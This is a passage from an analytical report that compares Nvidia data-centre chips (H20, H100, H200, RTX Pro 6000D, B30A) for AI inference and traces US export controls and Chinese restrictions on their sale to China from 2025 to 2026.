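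The H20's lead over the H100 may be smaller in practice than the bandwidth ratio suggests. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed single requests on four Nvidia chips, including the H100 but not the H20. For a model with about 7 billion 16-bit weights, the H100 took 14.8 milliseconds per token, compared with the 3.9 predicted from its bandwidth. It used only 27% of its peak bandwidth, while the much slower L4 used 81%.

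Part of the lost time was launch overhead, the delay while the server's main processor starts each small program on the chip. Chen removed much of it by recording the sequence of programs once and replaying it, which made the H100 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster. If the H20 had the same 10.9 milliseconds of extra delay as the H100, its lead on this model would be about 5% instead of 19%. This extra delay should matter less for a 70-billion-weight model, which takes far longer to read, and serving software already commonly uses the replay method.

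### Dividing the work between chips

An operator with both H100s and H20s could give each chip the work that suits it, using the H100s for prefill and the H20s for decode. Many services already run these two stages on separate servers and send the KV cache from the first to the second. Chinese companies can also pair Nvidia's chips with domestic ones. *Demystifying the Design Space and Best Practices for Heterogeneous LLM Inference* (2026) describes a production service for the model GLM-5.1 that runs prefill on the C600, a chip from the Chinese company MetaX, and decode on unspecified Nvidia Hopper chips.

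*MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work within decode. The system, built mainly at ByteDance, runs attention on H20s and the experts on L40S cards. Attention needs memory bandwidth to read the caches, while each expert needs arithmetic because it serves requests from many attention chips at once. Tokens travel between the two groups of chips at every layer, and the system processes several small batches at a time so that neither group sits idle.

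The reason for this split is price. By Zhu and colleagues' figures, an H800 costs 2.9 times as much as an H20. For the same money, the H20 provides 3.4 times the H800's memory bandwidth but only 43% of its BF16 computing speed, while the L40S provides about four times the H20's computing speed. The combination produced up to 1.86 times as many tokens per unit of cost as H20s alone running TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving software.

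Those tests used three mixture-of-experts models with a limit of 150 milliseconds per token. The approach may work less well for DeepSeek's models, whose attention needs much more arithmetic. The L40S is also hard to obtain legally in China. Its 362 dense BF16 TFLOPS give it a TPP of at least 5,792, so exporting it there has required a licence since October 2023.

Relative prices also affect how much the H20's slower decode matters. At ByteDance's prices, the H800 would produce only about 20% more output tokens than the H20 for the same money, despite being 3.4 times as fast on DeepSeek's models. At the server prices Tom's Hardware reported in early 2024, the H800 cost only 1.4 times as much as the H20, which would make the H20 a much worse buy.

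### When the claim holds

The claim that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 holds for decode when a chip serves few requests at once and spends most of its time reading weights. The lead can be much larger if the H100 runs out of memory for caches before the H20 does. The claim does not hold for prefill, and in decode the H20 loses its lead once the batch is large enough for arithmetic to limit its speed.

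Even a single user would notice the H20's slower prefill. In the 70-billion-weight example, the H20 finishes processing a 4,096-token prompt about 1.6 seconds after the H100, then gains 3.4 milliseconds on every token it generates. It completes the request first only if the answer is longer than about 485 tokens. This makes the H20 better suited to reasoning models, which often generate thousands of tokens before they answer, and the H100 better suited to tasks such as summarising a long document in a paragraph. For a company serving DeepSeek's models to many users at once, the H100 would probably be about three times as fast at both prefill and token generation.

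## April 2025 to December 2026: limits on memory bandwidth, Blackwell designs and the H200

### The April 2025 letters

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia, in an "is informed" letter from BIS, that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The law firm Miller & Chevalier explains that BIS uses these letters to warn a company privately of an unacceptable risk, such as diversion of its product, and that the warning triggers a licence requirement. BIS can act faster this way than by writing a rule, but outsiders cannot read the terms.

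The new requirement concerned memory bandwidth and link bandwidth, where the H20 equals or beats the H100. The government said it was concerned that the H20 "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Shortly before, IFP had argued that H20 sales already broke the restrictions on Chinese supercomputers, and had recommended such a letter. The requirement also covered AMD's MI308. AMD said it expected to apply for licences but had "no assurance" of getting them.

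BIS did not publish a rule setting out the bandwidth limits, and reports of them disagree. A Reuters report, in CP24's *Nvidia’s new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025), puts the memory limit at 1.4 TB/s. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (2025) puts it at 1.1 TB/s and adds that it applied regardless of a chip's TPP. The Reuters figure seems more likely, because Nvidia's next chip for China had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. Both figures are far below the H20's 4.0 TB/s.

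Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue the next quarter.

### The reversal and the dispute over H20 exports

Three months later the administration backtracked and promised licences for both the H20 and the MI308, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. Fortune (2025) reported in August that, in return, Nvidia would have to pay the US government 15% of its H20 sales to China, and that AMD faced the same terms.

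Few sales followed. In mid-September, CP24 reported that H20 shipments had not restarted, partly because Nvidia was sorting out the payment. Chinese authorities had also summoned companies including Tencent and ByteDance to explain why they were buying H20s, and raised concerns about information security. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese regulators then barred purchases of the H20. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) counts $5.25 billion of H20 sales in the first two quarters of Nvidia's financial year. Of that, $4.6 billion came in the first quarter and only about $650 million in the second, which ended in July.

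American analysts disagreed about whether to sell the H20 to China. IFP wanted BIS to stop the shipments and write a new rule for chips suited to inference. Somala's *Ban the H20* also opposed the sales. Both argued partly that the H20 beats the H100 at inference, which is true only under the conditions described in the previous section.

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* advocates selling China "highly capable (though not the most capable) chips". It argues that such sales weaken China's economic incentive to improve its own. If Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, caught up with American chips, its large base of installed devices would give customers outside the United States a reason to build their AI systems entirely on Huawei products.

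The available estimates suggest that Chinese chipmakers are short of manufacturing capacity rather than customers, so each H20 sold in China probably adds to the country's total computing power instead of taking a sale from Huawei. The Institute for Progress expected China to make only 1–4% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that Huawei would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia even if it made 800,000 chips that year, twice the highest public estimate of completed chips.

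This is a strong argument that H20 sales would have increased China's computing power in the short term, but a weaker answer to Brookings, which is concerned with investment over many years. The Institute for Progress replies that Beijing will create demand for domestic chips whatever Washington allows to be sold, and the ban on H20 purchases was an example.

### The RTX Pro 6000D

Nvidia designed the RTX Pro 6000D, which some reports called the B40, to fit the April limits. Like the B200, it is a Blackwell chip, but it uses GDDR7 memory instead of HBM.

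Memory bandwidth is the number of data lines between processor and memory multiplied by the speed of each line. The H100 has five stacks of HBM, each with 1,024 lines. GDDR7 cards have far fewer lines, though each is faster. The RTX 5090, a Blackwell gaming card, has 512 lines running at 28 gigabits per second, which gives 512 × 28 / 8 = 1,792 GB/s. A large GDDR7 card would need to lose only about a fifth of its bandwidth to fall below 1.4 TB/s, while the H100 would have to lose more than half.

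The RTX Pro 6000D has 1,398 GB/s of memory bandwidth, which is 35% of the H20's, 42% of the H100's and 17% of the B200's. For a single request to an 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits per weight, that would limit decoding to about 87 tokens per second, compared with 250 on the H20, 209 on the H100 and 500 on the B200.

Tom's Hardware's *Why nobody is buying Nvidia 6000D in China* notes that Nvidia did not publish formal specifications for the 6000D, so its computing speed is uncertain. But to sell it without a licence, Nvidia had to stay below the same TPP limit that applied to AMD's MI308, so the card has at most 30% of the H100's computing speed.

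Nvidia began shipping the RTX Pro 6000D in September 2025, but demand was weak. CP24 reports a price of about $7,000, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for an H20. That is about $5.00 per GB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with $2.50 to $3.00 for the H20. In buyers' tests, the RTX Pro 6000D was also slower than the RTX 5090, which was banned from export to China but available on the grey market for less than half the price. JPMorgan had expected Nvidia to produce about 1.5 million RTX Pro 6000Ds in the second half of 2025. Soon after shipments began, China barred its largest technology companies from buying them.

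### The B30A

Chinese companies were more interested in the B30A, a proposed Blackwell chip with HBM. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025) said it would have one processor die, compared with two in Nvidia's flagship B300, and about half the B300's computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market* put its memory at 144 GB. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated a memory bandwidth of 4.0 TB/s and a TPP of about 30,000. All of these figures come from press reports or estimates derived from them.

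The B30A would have had the same memory bandwidth as the H20, 19% more than the H100 and half as much as the B200. Its computing speed is harder to compare with that of the two Hopper chips because its TPP of 30,000, more than 12 times the H20's and almost twice the H100's, comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which they lack. The B300 is about three times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in FP8, so the 4-bit result determines its TPP.

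A chip with half the B300's speed would reach about 2,250 to 2,500 TFLOPS in FP8. It would be about eight times as fast as the H20 and half as fast as the B200, but only 14% to 26% faster than the H100. The FP8 comparison is probably the better guide to training, at least for 2025. The Institute for Progress itself warns that TPP can mislead when chips use different number formats, and industry experts told it that AI companies were not yet using Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed for training.

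The Institute for Progress objected to the B30A mainly because of its price. The chip would reportedly cost about $22,500, compared with $53,000 for a B300, so a Chinese company could make up for the weaker chip by buying two. The institute estimated that a B30A training cluster would cost about 20% more than an equally powerful B300 cluster, including the extra networking. Limiting each chip's speed does little to restrain buyers if they can get as many chips as they want at a proportionately lower price.

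In August 2025, President Donald Trump said he might allow a Blackwell chip with "30% to 50%" of its performance removed. In November the administration decided against exporting the B30A, and Nvidia never sold it in China.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025, the administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200 instead. The H200 has the same processor die as the H100 but six stacks of newer HBM rather than five, which raises memory capacity from 80 to 141 GB and bandwidth from 3.35 to 4.8 TB/s.

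The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. That bandwidth includes HBM and graphics memory such as GDDR7, so a designer cannot avoid the limit by changing the type of memory. BIS set no limit on link speed, but exporters must declare it.

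| Chip | Dense FP8 TFLOPS | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Under both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | Yes |
| H100 SXM | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.35 TB/s | Yes |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | About 20,900 | 6.0 TB/s | Yes |
| B30A (reported) | About 2,250–2,500 | About 30,000 | 4.0 TB/s | No, TPP too high |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8.0 TB/s | No, both too high |

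BIS names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of eligible chips. The MI325X is a version of the MI300X with more memory, and its TPP is less than 1% below the limit. The B30A is ineligible only because of its 4-bit speed. Its FP8 speed alone would give it a TPP of 18,000 to 20,000, which is under the limit.

The B30A would not have qualified even without 4-bit arithmetic, because a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. For each model, the total computing power exported to China also cannot exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. A chip designed only for China has no American sales, so its quota would be zero. Nvidia therefore cannot use the new review policy for special chips designed to fall just below each limit, which has been its usual approach.

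Exporters also have to show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. Buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, while shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States first, where the government collects a 25% tariff.

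The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP and 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. In the 70-billion-weight example from the previous section, reading the weights takes 14.6 milliseconds on the H200, compared with 17.5 on the H20. The H200 has room for the KV caches of about 54 requests of 4,000 tokens, compared with 20 on the H20. If both chips' memories were full, one H200 would produce about 2.2 times as many tokens per second as one H20. In large batches spread over many chips, that ratio could approach 6.7.

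The Council on Foreign Relations calls the H200 "the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export to China", with over six times the H20's processing power and 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A. But the H800, which was legal to sell in China until October 2023, had essentially the same computing speed. The H200's advantages over the H800 are its memory and its full-speed NVLink.

The H200 is much slower than the B200, but not much worse value for inference. At the server rental prices that the Institute for Progress collected, the H200 provides 94% of the B200's memory bandwidth per dollar and 70% of its FP8 speed per dollar. The number of chips that reached China would therefore matter more than the speed of each one. A Chinese company with enough H200s could build a training cluster as powerful as an American one, and the Institute estimates that it would cost about 50% more than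 one built with B300s.

### Approvals and deliveries

By May 2026, the United States had approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, but very few had arrived by summer. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that his statement covered both the mainland and Hong Kong.

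In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Their American licences allowed each company to buy up to 100,000, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Most of the chips each company was allowed to buy had to stay outside mainland China.

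By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which was restricting H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. In early November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing kept out most of the supply even though it had access to a much better chip than the H20, which counts against two predictions from late 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations had considered China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, and the Institute for Progress had expected Chinese restrictions on Nvidia chips to be short-lived or limited.

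Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At the 2025 H200 prices given by the Institute for Progress, $40,000 to $55,000, that would buy about 44,000 to 60,000 chips, a tenth or less of the 600,000 said to be stored in Hong Kong. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the Hong Kong figure is too high.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". Its sales forecast for the next quarter included none of these products. The US government had issued new export rules the day before, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kress did not say whether the rules had caused the halt or whether it would be permanent. Nvidia had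 not announced a restart by early December.
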